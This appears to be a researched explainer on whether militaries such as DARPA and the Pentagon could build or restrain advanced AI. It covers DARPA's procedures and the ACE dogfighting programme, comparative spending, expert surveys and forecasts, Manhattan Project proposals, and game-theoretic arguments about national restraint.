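# Military organisations as developers of advanced AI, and whether defence research such as DARPA's can be restrained

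## What DARPA does and who builds advanced AI today

Armed forces have paid for research on artificial intelligence for most of the field's history. Some writers on the risks of AI expected a military, or another arm of the state, to be the first to build a system as capable as a person, and a few took comfort from the prospect, since a government that runs a project can also stop it. Others thought the comfort false, because defence research is about the last thing a government will give up. The usual example is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, or DARPA, which pays for risky long-range research on behalf of the US Department of Defense. (The Trump administration calls the department the Department of War. Most people call it the Pentagon.)

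Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people can. Superintelligence far exceeds people in nearly all of them. "Advanced AI" is a looser term for AI at or above human level in most intellectual work, and a frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, whatever its level. Official American usage now makes these terms less clear. The federal government has adopted "super intelligence" as its word for AI of every kind, according to Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, and some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate. The Pentagon's AI office has a new name to match and a redesigned website. Experts who spoke to Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, urged it to share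 as much with the public as the old office did.

### How DARPA works

The Department of Defense created DARPA in 1958, partly in response to the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik the year before. The agency was called ARPA until 1972, and again for a few years in the 1990s. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), an overview for members of Congress, puts the staff at a little over 200, about 100 of them programme managers. DARPA has no laboratories of its own and contracts its research out to others. In fiscal year 2020, companies did 62 percent of this research by value ($2.3 billion), universities 18 percent ($668 million), and federal laboratories and similar bodies 11 percent.

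Nearly everything at DARPA depends on the programme manager, who typically comes from a university or a company, stays three to five years, thinks up a programme and chooses the teams. Managers at the National Science Foundation, a civilian funder, mostly inherit their programmes and follow the rankings of outside reviewers, whereas peer review is optional at DARPA. A DARPA manager still needs the approval of both an office director and the agency's director to start or end a project. About a quarter of the managers leave each year, which the agency regards as healthy. This turnover probably makes projects easier to end, since nobody has built a career on one, but critics complain that work is duplicated because the people who remember the last attempt have gone.

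DARPA does cancel projects. During the Vietnam War it funded a "mechanical elephant" to carry loads through the jungle, until a director named Rechtin called it a "damn fool" project and cancelled it before Congress could examine it. In 2011 a hypersonic test vehicle broke apart nine minutes into a thirty-minute flight, and that programme ended the same year. These projects were judged unworkable or silly. DARPA's procedures are much less useful for deciding that a technology works but should not exist. For neuroscience, the agency has required managers to consult an independent panel on ethical, legal and social questions from the start of a project, though critics still say DARPA examines the ethics of its research too little.

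Congress funds DARPA each year through the defence budget. Until Congress repealed the requirement in 2015, DARPA had to send it a strategic plan every two years, with the agency's long-term goals and the programmes meant to reach them. Members now vote on DARPA's funding without that plan.

Much of the technology that came out of this research had civilian as well as military uses, including the internet, satellite positioning and speech recognition. Such technology is called "dual-use", and AI is an extreme example.

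### One programme, from call to cockpit

Air Combat Evolution (ACE) is a good DARPA programme to follow because it went from a press notice to fighters in the air. *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019) announced DARPA's aim of automating the dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft within sight of each other. DARPA expected real dogfights to be rare, but wanted to use them to get pilots to trust AI with something hard. The work would move from simulation to small aircraft and then full-size ones, with the difficulty rising only once human pilots were confident in the software.

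Before that notice went out, the programme manager, Air Force officer Dan Javorsek, needed approval from the two directors above him. If either had refused, the programme would not have gone ahead, and the public might never have heard of it.

Researchers and companies had the next chance to stop ACE, by declining to bid. DARPA held a day for prospective bidders in May 2019, and a notice on a British government export site, *United States - Air Combat Evolution (ACE)* (2019), shows that the formal call ran from 6 June to 22 July. One firm's refusal does little when others are willing, and DARPA had made a particular effort to attract more bidders. It invited small companies and academics with hardly any defence experience, and arranged a separate tournament, the AlphaDogfight Trials, to draw in people from the simulation and gaming world. DARPA can also limit who submits full proposals. Under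 its *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* (2026), a standing call for ideas, teams send an abstract first and submit a full proposal only if invited.

DARPA then awarded contracts for its Air Combat Evolution program. The Washington Times (2020) described four strands of work: developing algorithms for individual fights, building pilots' trust in them, scaling up to large forces, and installing the algorithms in real aircraft. The first contract, for $10.6 million, went to Skunk Works, a division of Lockheed Martin. Dynetics won $12.3 million for Phase 1 of the scaling work, according to Shephard Media's *Dynetics secures DARPA Air Combat Evolution Phase 1*, and $2.6 million over 16 months for Phase 2, according to ASDNews' *Dynetics Selected for the 2nd Phase of Darpa's Ace Program* (2022).

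DARPA can stop a programme most easily between phases. Managers set milestones before the programme begins, compare the results with them, and can decide not to award the next contract. The contractor can also withdraw then. Congress can intervene every year by cutting the money or forbidding its use for a particular purpose, as it did with a DARPA surveillance programme in 2003.

ACE advanced to a second phase, in which DARPA issued a new call for firms to convert F-16 fighters, as described in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA to outfit F-16D jet fighter with artificial intelligence (AI)*. That brought the programme to the point of handover to the armed services, where a surprising amount of DARPA's work ends. DARPA funds basic research, applied research and early demonstration, but not the engineering that turns a demonstration into equipment. One of the services has to want the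 technology enough to pay for that engineering, and often none does. The Air Force, for example, at first resisted stealth aircraft, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The Air Force was a partner in ACE well before the program ended. An AI agent flew a one-off test jet, the X-62A, in a dogfight. Contractors then built a kit that lets the pilot of an ordinary F-16 pass control to an AI agent by flipping a switch. In July 2026, DARPA announced that a jet with the kit was in flight testing (*DARPA, U.S. Air Force fly AI-controlled F-16*, 2026). A human pilot stays in the cockpit to monitor the AI.

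DARPA had started work on the successor programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), long before this. It asked industry for proposals in November 2022, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA calling for AI ‘reinforcements’ to bolster US air combat capability* (2022). AIR will use the converted F-16s to test several AI agents. Its goal is combat beyond visual range, which Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* presents as the next step now that AI routinely flies mock dogfights. According to the July announcement, AIR's programme manager was leaving that month and his successor had arrived, while the deputy, who works for the Air Force Research Laboratory, was staying on to provide continuity.

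If Congress had cut AIR from the budget at that point, the work could have continued under the Air Force, which would still have had the jets, the laboratory and the deputy manager. Displacement occurs when work that has been stopped continues under another agency, contractor or country. Any claim that a government shut down a programme needs to be checked for it.

### Paying, building and controlling

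DARPA paid for the work on the AI in those jets, and contractors wrote most of the software and built the equipment. The Air Force will decide whether such agents ever fly in combat, and under what rules. This division of roles makes it hard to single out one organisation as the AI's "military developer".

The roles are divided differently when a commercial chatbot runs on a military network. Investors and customers paid for the model, a company built it, and the ministry controls its use only as far as the contract allows, which has already led to public disputes between AI companies and the Pentagon. A funder can end the work by withholding money, provided nobody else steps in, and a builder can refuse to do it. An organisation that only controls use can write rules for its own staff or leave the system switched off, but the system still exists and the company will go on to build the next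 one. A forecast that "the military" will be first to AGI is therefore of little help in judging who could stop it unless the forecaster specifies whether the military would fund the system, build it or only control its use.

### Who builds and who buys in December 2026

The strongest AI models now come from companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which also have stronger models they have not released. Defence ministries mostly buy and adapt commercial models. In August 2026 the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok, the model from Elon Musk's AI company, to a staff portal that already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). That January, the Secretary of Defense had signed a memorandum ordering an "AI-first" fighting force. The memorandum requires systems whose parts the military can replace "at commercial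 velocity", a line that Singh (2026) quotes with disapproval in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*. This requirement suggests that the military expects to buy better products every few months. When the White House announced an executive order and an accord with the industry in September, the vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

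A discovery in cryptography shows how far the initiative has moved from the state to companies. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. One would once have expected a state codebreaking agency to find such weaknesses itself, but here the government learned of them from two firms. The companies describe their report as prompt but will not publish exact timelines, so outsiders cannot tell how long they knew before the government did. In the terms used above, the companies did the building, and the government got a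 say over use because the companies approached it.

Spending follows the same pattern. DARPA's website lists a budget of $4.322 billion for fiscal year 2026 and a presidential request of $5.039 billion for 2027. The wider Pentagon requests for 2027 come from the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026). The company figures are the totals that Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta reported to investors for 2025, and all three planned to spend at least 50% more in 2026.

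| Who | What the money covers | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | All its research, fiscal 2026 | $4.3 billion | Granted |
| DARPA | All its research, fiscal 2027 | $5.0 billion | Requested |
| Pentagon | AI and joint command and control, fiscal 2027 | $58.5 billion | Requested |
| Pentagon | Part of that sum: a "sovereign AI Arsenal" of computing infrastructure | $46.0 billion | Requested, needs a separate bill |
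| Pentagon | Part of that sum: leading-edge AI research | $2.2 billion | Requested |
| Pentagon | Autonomous and remotely operated systems, fiscal 2027 | $54.0 billion | Requested, $39.2 billion of it in the separate bill |
| Amazon | All capital spending, 2025 | about $130 billion | Spent |
| Alphabet | All capital spending, 2025 | about $91 billion | Spent |
| Meta | All capital spending, 2025 | about $72 billion | Spent |

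The comparison is rough because Amazon's total includes warehouses, DARPA's includes biology and hypersonics, and capital spending leaves out salaries. But Alphabet's capital spending alone was about twenty times DARPA's entire budget, and no plausible correction would close that gap. DARPA's share of the Pentagon's research and development money has also fallen, from 6.4 percent in 1996 to 3.3 percent in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service. It is about 3 percent of the regular 2026 total in the Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026).

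Pentagon AI spending is hard to measure because there is no agreed definition of what counts. In *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, Konaev, Chahal and colleagues (2020) searched the 2020 research budgets for keywords and classed 287 of 2,312 budget components as related to AI and 789 as related to autonomy, with considerable overlap. They warned that managers may add AI terms to the descriptions of programmes that have little to do with it. For 2021 the Pentagon requested $800 million for AI and $1.7 billion for autonomy. The 2027 request is far larger, though most of the increase is for the AI Arsenal and drones. The Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, which received $225.9 million in 2026, would get $54.6 billion, only $1 billion of it in the regular budget, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

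The rest depends on a $350 billion package outside the regular budget, which Congress has not passed. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) assigns $102.5 billion of it to "next generation technology and autonomy". *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"* (Mesa, 2026) reported in mid-November that the House had got no further than a framework with $60 billion for defence, and that the Senate had not voted on one before the midterm elections. A week later, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said that a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Senate appropriators did move nearly $69 billion of the package into the regular budget, prioritising missile defence, drones and munitions.

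Without the Arsenal, the AI request is $12.5 billion, a little under 1 percent of the Pentagon's total request. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the writing of the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, gave a similar estimate to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025.

The plans for the Arsenal include new data centres with the department's own AI chips and supercomputers, as DefenseScoop reported. Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*, put the supercomputing request at $29.5 billion. With that much hardware, the department could in principle train a frontier model itself. But it would also need the researchers, who mostly work for the AI companies, so it seems more likely that it would use the hardware to run models it had bought.

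### China's military-civil fusion

In China, too, companies build most of the leading models, but the state demands more of them. Xi Jinping made "military-civil fusion" a national strategy in the mid-2010s, and a Communist Party commission that he chairs has overseen it since 2017. Under the strategy, civilian firms, universities and the armed forces are meant to share research, equipment and people. In practice, this has meant military tenders open to private companies, joint laboratories and state investment funds.

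How much the armed forces get from the leading AI firms this way is uncertain. Only some of the tenders are public, and a contract shows that the military bought something, but not that it directs the firm's research. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai, two American analysts, argued in 2021 that officials in Washington were treating an aspiration as a finished system. Freely downloadable models add to the uncertainty, because a military laboratory can adapt one without its maker knowing. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers with links to the Chinese military had done this with Llama, an American model from Meta. Scharre doubts that the two countries are in a spending race. He calls their rivalry an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to whichever military first works out how to use what the companies have built.

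## Who researchers expected to build human-level AI first

In January 2011 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, surveyed participants at its conference on machine intelligence. One question was what type of organisation would most likely be first to develop a machine that could substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The results support a weaker claim than that researchers expected the military to get there first.

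For *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) asked participants how likely human-level AI was to be developed first by industry, academia, "military/government", a small independent group or individual, an open source project, or "other". Industry, academia and the military got the highest probabilities, with no statistically significant difference between them. Participants expected a large organisation to be first but did not agree on which kind. Only 35 people responded, a response rate of about 41%. With so few answers, a real gap between industry and the military could easily have gone undetected, so the survey does not show that participants thought the three equally likely.

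The survey also treated "Military/government" as a single category, so its results don't distinguish participants who had a civilian agency in mind from those who were thinking of DARPA. One participant pointed out that military and government AI draws on industry and academia. Sandberg and Bostrom added that a state would presumably take over a breakthrough quickly if it looked strategically useful. Someone who agreed with that prediction could still have put most of their probability on industry, because it concerns who would end up in control of the AI rather than who would build it first.

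About half the participants worked in AI, robotics or other computer science, and philosophers were the next largest group. Participants' answers on who would be first did not differ significantly by field. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that the participants had selected themselves and that some had come in groups that probably shared the same views. Sandberg repeated the warning in his blog post *When will we get our robot overlords?* (2011), writing that the study "doesn't prove anything in particular".

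Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people, most of them active AI researchers, at AGI-09, a 2009 research conference on AGI. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, they asked participants how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if the first AGI came from the US military, from a company seeking profit, or from an open source project. There was no consensus on how dangerous a military AGI would be, and the answers don't show how likely participants thought the military was to build AGI first. Another result bears indirectly on the military's chances. When asked to imagine $100 billion of extra funding, participants changed their forecasts of when AGI would arrive by only a few years. If they were right that money mattered so little, a government's ability to spend more would not have been much of an advantage.

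*Poll results on AGI*, a write-up on the forum LessWrong, covers an informal poll of 74 AI enthusiasts that was under way when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Three-quarters agreed that corporate or academic laboratories were likely to build AGI before any state did, 18% passed, and about 7% disagreed. Yet 60% also thought that a large enough AI catastrophe could move the US government to carry out a "pivotal act", which in this community means a drastic step that permanently changes the course of AI development.

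### Why the state looked like the favourite

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013, revised until 2016), Brian Tomasik, a writer on the reduction of suffering, gave reasons to expect governments to build human-level AI first. He argued that advanced AI would threaten national security and that only very naive militaries would leave it in private hands indefinitely. He expected the American armed forces to eventually confiscate the work of a company such as Google or Facebook, unless the military already had a secret lead. He allowed that the government as a whole might be slow with computers, but said that DARPA and the National Security Agency were not. As evidence of what the government could do when it tried, he cited the Manhattan Project, the space race and ARPANET, the DARPA network that grew into the internet. He also quoted Sam Altman,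 who now runs OpenAI, as saying that governments were likely to "out-resource any private company" once they got serious about superhuman AI.

Tomasik allowed that private research might escape government confiscation if an AI improved too suddenly for anyone in government to see it coming, if the developers worked in hiding, or if they moved to a country that would protect them. He concluded that governments would probably come to control AI development "or at least partner closely with Google".

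The part about partnership has proved much more accurate than the part about resources. Alphabet alone now spends many times DARPA's budget on equipment. The leading companies built their models in public, with no need to hide, while selling them to the government. Governments may still decide to outspend them, but a government that starts late has to overtake companies already spending at the scale of a large national programme.

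A second, more technical reason to expect the military was robotics. Tomasik thought that general intelligence might well emerge first in robots, since a robot needs clear goals and has to act effectively in the world, whereas Google's search and Facebook's image recognition could work without anything so general. Armed forces were already competing to build drones, which would give them a head start if robots led to AGI. So far, however, the most general systems have developed from models trained to predict text, and the organisations best placed to build those had large data centres and consumer businesses.

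### Counting the projects

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American research organisation, searched for projects that were openly trying to build AGI, rather than polling people on what they expected. Baum (2017), in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects*, found 45 projects, most of them academic or corporate. In a second search, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, found 72 active projects. Private companies ran or took part in 39, academic institutions in 15 and governments in three.

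Only nine of the 72 projects had identifiable military connections, even though the researchers counted any military funding or collaboration, including for work unrelated to AGI. Six of the nine were university projects, such as ACT-R at Carnegie Mellon and Soar at the University of Michigan, which build computer models of how a mind is organised. Most of the connections were grants for basic research from DARPA, the US Navy's research office and similar funders, but a few went further. Cyc, a company project begun in 1984, had worked on terrorism analysis for American defence agencies, and a firm spun off from Soar advertised military applications. Two Chinese government projects had collaborated with the Chinese Academy of Military Medical Sciences. Fitzgerald and her colleagues found no sign that any military was pursuing AGI as a major strategic goal.

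The size of the projects matters more than their number. The four largest were DeepMind, OpenAI and two brain-simulation projects based in Lausanne, and none of them was among the nine. One of the Lausanne projects, the Human Brain Project, could not have taken on military work because its European Union funding restricted it to civil purposes. The earlier list included a project at Singapore's main defence research agency, but that project seems to have ended when its leader left.

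The count of nine projects with military connections is a minimum. The researchers could not establish whether another 61 had one, and recorded a firm "no" for only two. They thought many of the 61 probably had none, because those projects did no military work and were not at institutions that tend to get defence grants, such as American universities. The researchers used only public information, mostly in English, and excluded secret programmes.

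The survey also left out deep-learning groups that did not openly aim at AGI, because deep learning, the technique behind today's frontier models, had become too large a field to cover project by project. This gap could have ruined the survey, but OpenAI and DeepMind did openly aim at AGI, so the list includes two of the organisations that went on to matter most. A secret military project remains possible, but one that could compete today would need a great many chips and several hundred scarce researchers, both of which are much harder to hide than a university grant.

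### The 2025 workshop

In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, put the question to a small group of experts and published the results as *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development*. The organisers listed 82 candidates and invited 26, of whom 11 took part. Six were professional forecasters. The other five were experts on American AI policy, whose experience included the Pentagon, the CIA, a national laboratory and the government divisions of two large AI companies. They met online for three hours. Each made a private forecast, saw the others' forecasts and reasons under pseudonyms, looked at historical data, discussed the disagreements and then forecast again, without having to reach a consensus.

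"Advanced AI" is too vague to forecast, so the organisers defined AIR-10, a system that makes leading teams ten times faster at inventing better AI algorithms and designs. In principle, one could test for it by giving some teams ten weeks without any AI made after 2022 and others one week with the new system, then having judges compare the work blind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has defined AGI in similar terms.

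The organisers were just as strict about what counts as a state-led project. The US government must decide whether and when to start and stop developing the model, and must also acquire the finished model and decide how to use it. They gave two examples that fall short. In one, the White House gets a daily report on a company's training run and can halt it, but never does, and the company releases the model as it likes. In the other, the government has no part in the training, but the law requires the company to hand over a copy of any model with military uses.

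Participants then had to assume that somebody in the United States would develop the first AIR-10 by the end of 2035. On average, they gave a 34% chance that a state-led project would develop it. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%. The average 90% interval ran from 11% to 61%. Each participant's interval was the range in which they thought an ideal forecaster with all the available information would place the probability.

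The 34% is the sum of five routes:

| Route | How it would work | Probability | An objection from participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium | The government coordinates two or more laboratories in one project | 14% | Rival companies may not work well together |
| Private contractor | One company agrees to do all the work under contract | 9% | The government will not want to pick a winner |
| Government laboratory | One government laboratory does all the work | 4% | These laboratories are far behind in computing power and talent |
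| Nationalisation | A company starts the project and a government laboratory finishes it | 4% | The public and lobbyists would probably oppose it |
| Legal compulsion | The government forces one company to do the work | 3% | Companies are already trying to build the system |

Routes that need companies to cooperate make up 23 of the 34 percentage points, assuming most laboratories in a consortium would be private. Outright seizure, which Tomasik thought likely, gets 4%, or 7% if legal compulsion is included. Participants thought a government was more likely to nationalise a company after seeing an impressive finished model than halfway through training, but nationalisation at that later stage would not count under the workshop's definition.

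The main reason participants gave for expecting a state-led project was that Washington might stop relying on private companies if China seemed about to match or overtake the United States. The arguments against were that the government prefers to support private industry, lacks in-house expertise, and moves slowly, while AIR-10 might arrive within a few years. Another was that the government is more likely to acquire a powerful system that someone else has built than to build one itself. One participant doubted that officials would notice AIR-10, since a system that speeds up AI research is less striking than one that helps to design a weapon.

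An estimate based on past inventions was higher. The organisers classified 35 American innovations by whether a state-led project had developed them, and sorted them into five overlapping groups. The state led 78% of very expensive "megaprojects", 63% of ambitious scientific technologies, 57% of important dual-use technologies and 40% of general-purpose technologies, but only 23% of historically significant AI systems. A simple statistical model that weighted the groups equally gave a 59% chance of a state-led AIR-10, with an interval from 21% to 88%.

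Eight of the eleven participants said they had raised their forecasts because of this data, but the increases were small. Their first forecasts closely predict their last ones, with an R² of 0.9 (1 would be a perfect fit). They may have been right to make only small changes. Most megaprojects were government projects because few private firms could pay for them, but private firms already pay for AI. The 23% for earlier AI systems comes from the most similar technology, although most of those systems were cheap by today's standards and did not alarm the US government.

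### How much of that is military

A state-led project could be civilian. The Department of Energy, for example, owns the national laboratories, including those that design nuclear weapons, and has more supercomputers than the Pentagon. Workshop participants were therefore asked who would control a state-led project if there were one. They estimated a 46% chance that it would be the Department of Defense or an intelligence agency. The policy experts put the chance at 53% and the forecasters at 40%.

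Participants who leaned towards the military reasoned that national security would be the main motive for the project, and that the Pentagon has a large budget with support from both parties. Others thought military control would look bad or shut out the foreign researchers the leading laboratories depend on. Past innovations again point to the military more strongly than the participants did. A simple average of the five groups of innovations suggests 77%, but the organisers calculated that figure only after the workshop, so the participants could not take it into account.

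This group's estimates imply a chance of roughly 16% (34% times 46%) that a project under military or intelligence control builds the first AIR-10. The forecasters' figures alone give 11%, and the policy experts' give 21%. Keeping the 46% fixed and using the ends of the interval for the 34% gives a range of 5% to 28%. Even this range is approximate, because multiplying two group averages is not the same as averaging the answers each person would have given.

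The 16% figure also assumes that the first such system appears in the United States by the end of 2035. It doesn't cover a Chinese military project, or a system that a company builds and the Pentagon buys a month later, which resembles how the American military gets its AI now. Since the figure includes the intelligence agencies, the chance for the armed forces alone must be lower.

Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where members of the public forecast events, are lower. The workshop's organisers cited its forecast of 13% that a government project would develop the first "transformative AI", meaning AI with an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution. What appears to be the same question, *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023), later stood at 15% for a government and 76% for a for-profit company. The forecast that a government project will build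 the first AGI, in *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* (2021), was 10% in an older reading and 11% in 2026, when the forecast for a for-profit corporation was 87%. Another Metaculus forecast, shown in a sidebar to *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?*, divided the chances among named developers and gave Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI a combined 81%.

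The gap between 34% and 11% is wider than it looks. The Metaculus question about AGI does not require the developer to be American or to finish by 2035, and both differences should make its probability higher. The two forecasts also use different thresholds for the AI, which could widen or narrow the gap. People who have worked for the Pentagon or the CIA may find a government project easier to imagine than the average Metaculus user does, or they may know more about how the US government would react to a scare.

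The website's figures are weak evidence, though. Fewer than a hundred people had answered the government question, and another group of forecasters there once gave a "nationalized organization" a 12% chance, slightly more than they gave a government project of any kind, even though the first is presumably an example of the second. Still, a state project was not the likelier outcome on the website or at the workshop, and a military one was even less likely.

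### Calls for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project" to build AGI. Aschenbrenner had predicted that year that the government would have some such project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and officials to start asking whether they needed one. The prediction market *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?* let people bet on such a project, with the conditions that at least 200 core researchers move to a secure location, that it is mainly a national security project, and that a trillion-dollar computing cluster is built. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, the government takes control of key decisions at the leading American company by 2027.

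On Metaculus, the median answer to *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* (2020) was November 2027 in autumn 2025 and February 2028 in 2026. The site's median date for the first general AI system was November 2030. Together with the 11% for a government developer, these forecasts imply that a large national project may well start before AGI arrives and still not build it. A government could spend heavily and lose to the companies, or it could pay them to do the work and leave them in charge.

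Official policy has so far kept to the second pattern. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to begin the Genesis Mission, which uses federal data and supercomputers to build AI. His order compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but the goal was scientific discovery, with companies as partners. The Pentagon's "AI-first" memorandum and the White House accord with the industry, both from 2026, also left companies to build the models. The "AI Arsenal" in the Pentagon's 2027 budget request is the largest step in the other direction. By the workshop's definition, however, it would be a state-led AGI project only if the government also used it to train an AGI model or took over deciding when a company starts and stops.

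Outside government, the argument over public ownership has become sharper. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that it cannot stay in the hands of oligarchs when people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives are at stake. Adam Thierer disagrees in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or state ownership in the name of things like safety, security and jobs. That pattern is a fair reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it does not show that they are wrong this time, and the United States did put nuclear weapons under government control.

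The workshop's participants were more worried about whether nationalisation would work. Employees might resign in protest, and private companies might stop innovating. The organisers' historical data contained no case of the government taking over a company's project halfway through. A sudden disaster could change the politics, but one participant thought officials follow the companies closely enough that they would probably not be surprised.

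In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The analogy fails on the question of who could stop the work. No company was building an atomic bomb for profit in 1942, so if Roosevelt had cancelled the Manhattan Project, American work on the bomb would mostly have ended. If a president cancelled a government AGI project today, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could continue their own work and hire the project's staff. To get the control that Roosevelt had, the government would first have to close down the private competition. One workshop participant described such a route, in which the government bans private AGI research and then hires the researchers for its own laboratory. The government-laboratory route as a whole got 4%.

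A government can also gain the power to stop a company without owning any of it. In the workshop's first example, the White House gets daily reports and can halt the training run, but the project does not count as state-led. Tomasik similarly wrote in 2013 that governments might be able to impose moratoria on private developers once they recognised the problem. The chance that the government will be able to stop the work is therefore not the same as the 34%, and could be much higher, depending on what laws Congress passes.

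A government may be least willing to stop AI development when it leads the project itself. The workshop's participants thought that a state-led project would most likely begin because China was catching up. An administration that took over AI development for that reason would have full authority to halt it, but would have just told the country that the work had to continue to stay ahead of China.

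## The arguments that defence research cannot be restrained

The most common argument against restraint is that if one country stops, a worse one will carry on. An administration that took over AI development to stay ahead of China would be acting on this argument. Other arguments are that states could easily hide AI research, that it is hard to define what they would be giving up, that weapons programmes have strong defenders at home, and that past agreements achieved little.

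### Rivalry

The argument from rivalry holds that advanced AI gives a military advantage, which some states will pursue whatever anyone else does. If the United States halted its own research, advanced AI would still be developed, but by states that would put it to worse use than the United States would. McGinnis (2010), a law professor, made this argument in *Accelerating AI* against Bill Joy, the former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, who had called for the relinquishment of technologies that could lead to human-level AI. McGinnis thought an American withdrawal would even give "rogue nations" more reason to develop AI. He added that a worldwide agreement would meet the same obstacles as nuclear disarmament, with countries like North Korea and Iran refusing to go along.

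Officers in training seem to reason the same way. In a footnote quoted by the Center on Long-Term Risk, the philosopher David Chalmers describes asking cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government might try to prevent advanced AI because of its risks. They agreed that it would not, since prevention would only make a foreign power more likely to develop it first. Their answer was a prediction about American behaviour from a single conversation, and it does not show that the behaviour would be wise. The idea is still current. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, considers independent, cutting-edge AI essential to being a great power, for economic and military reasons.

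So far this is a case against stopping alone. Whether two states could stop together depends on how they rank the possible outcomes. Suppose each can halt or build, and each ranks the four results from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). On McGinnis's view of the world, a state likes winning best, then a joint halt, then a race, and likes halting while its rival builds least of all. State A's rank comes first in each cell:

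| | B halts | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by building, whatever B does. Building gets A 4 instead of 3 if B halts, and 2 instead of 1 if B builds. B faces the same choice, so both build and get their third-best outcome, although each would prefer a joint halt. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose both states rank a joint halt above winning, perhaps because they think the winner could lose control of what it had built:

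| | B halts | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A builds** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The game is now a stag hunt, in which A should halt if it expects B to halt but should still build if it expects B to build. Both a joint halt and a race are stable, and the outcome depends on how far the states trust each other.

Ranks cannot show how much trust is enough, so let the outcomes have values: H for a joint halt, W for winning, R for a race and L for halting while the rival builds. If A thinks B will halt with probability p, then A does better by halting when pH + (1 − p)L is greater than pW + (1 − p)R. Rearranged, that is:

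p > (R − L) / ((R − L) + (H − W))

With values of 10, 8, 3 and 0, A has to be more than 60% confident that B will halt before it halts too. If A decides that a race would be nearly as bad as losing, and lowers R from 3 to 1, the threshold falls to about 33%. A government that fears the technology itself needs less confidence that its rival will halt, and this is probably the best reply to the argument from rivalry.

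Shulman and Armstrong, two researchers on AI risk, argue that states have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, because an AI accident could threaten everyone while the benefits of being first go to one state. But they also explain why a state might make winning its top priority. The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. If AI sped up research enough, a lead as long as the gaps between those tests, or even of a few months, could put the leader many generations of technology ahead and let it safely disarm its rivals.

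The second table applies only if both states fear the technology. If only A fears it, B will build it regardless, and A, expecting this, will build it too. Shulman and Armstrong think the states least worried about the risk are the most likely to take the lead. Additional competitors make trust even harder. The economist James Miller has pointed out that companies face the same temptation, since each reasons that if it doesn't take a risk, somebody else will.

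McGinnis was fairly relaxed about the risk. He did not rule out that some research might produce a malevolent AI, but he thought the greatest problem was an AI indifferent to people, and that programmers could correct indifference much more easily than malice. He wanted the government to fund research on "friendly" AI, with panels of scientists choosing the projects, as they do for medical grants. Anyone who shares his confidence has good reason to put winning first. Much of the disagreement about whether states could stop is about whether the winner would stay in control of its AI.

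### Detection

Two states that both want to halt AI research still need to know whether the other is complying, and McGinnis thought they could not. International bodies already struggle to verify bans on nuclear weapons, which require relatively few technologies but large industrial facilities. AI could be developed in many ways, and people can do the research "in a garage" or at any college. He reasoned that if inspectors cannot verify a nuclear ban, they will not be able to verify a ban on AI research, and that a government might not even be able to enforce one on its own residents.

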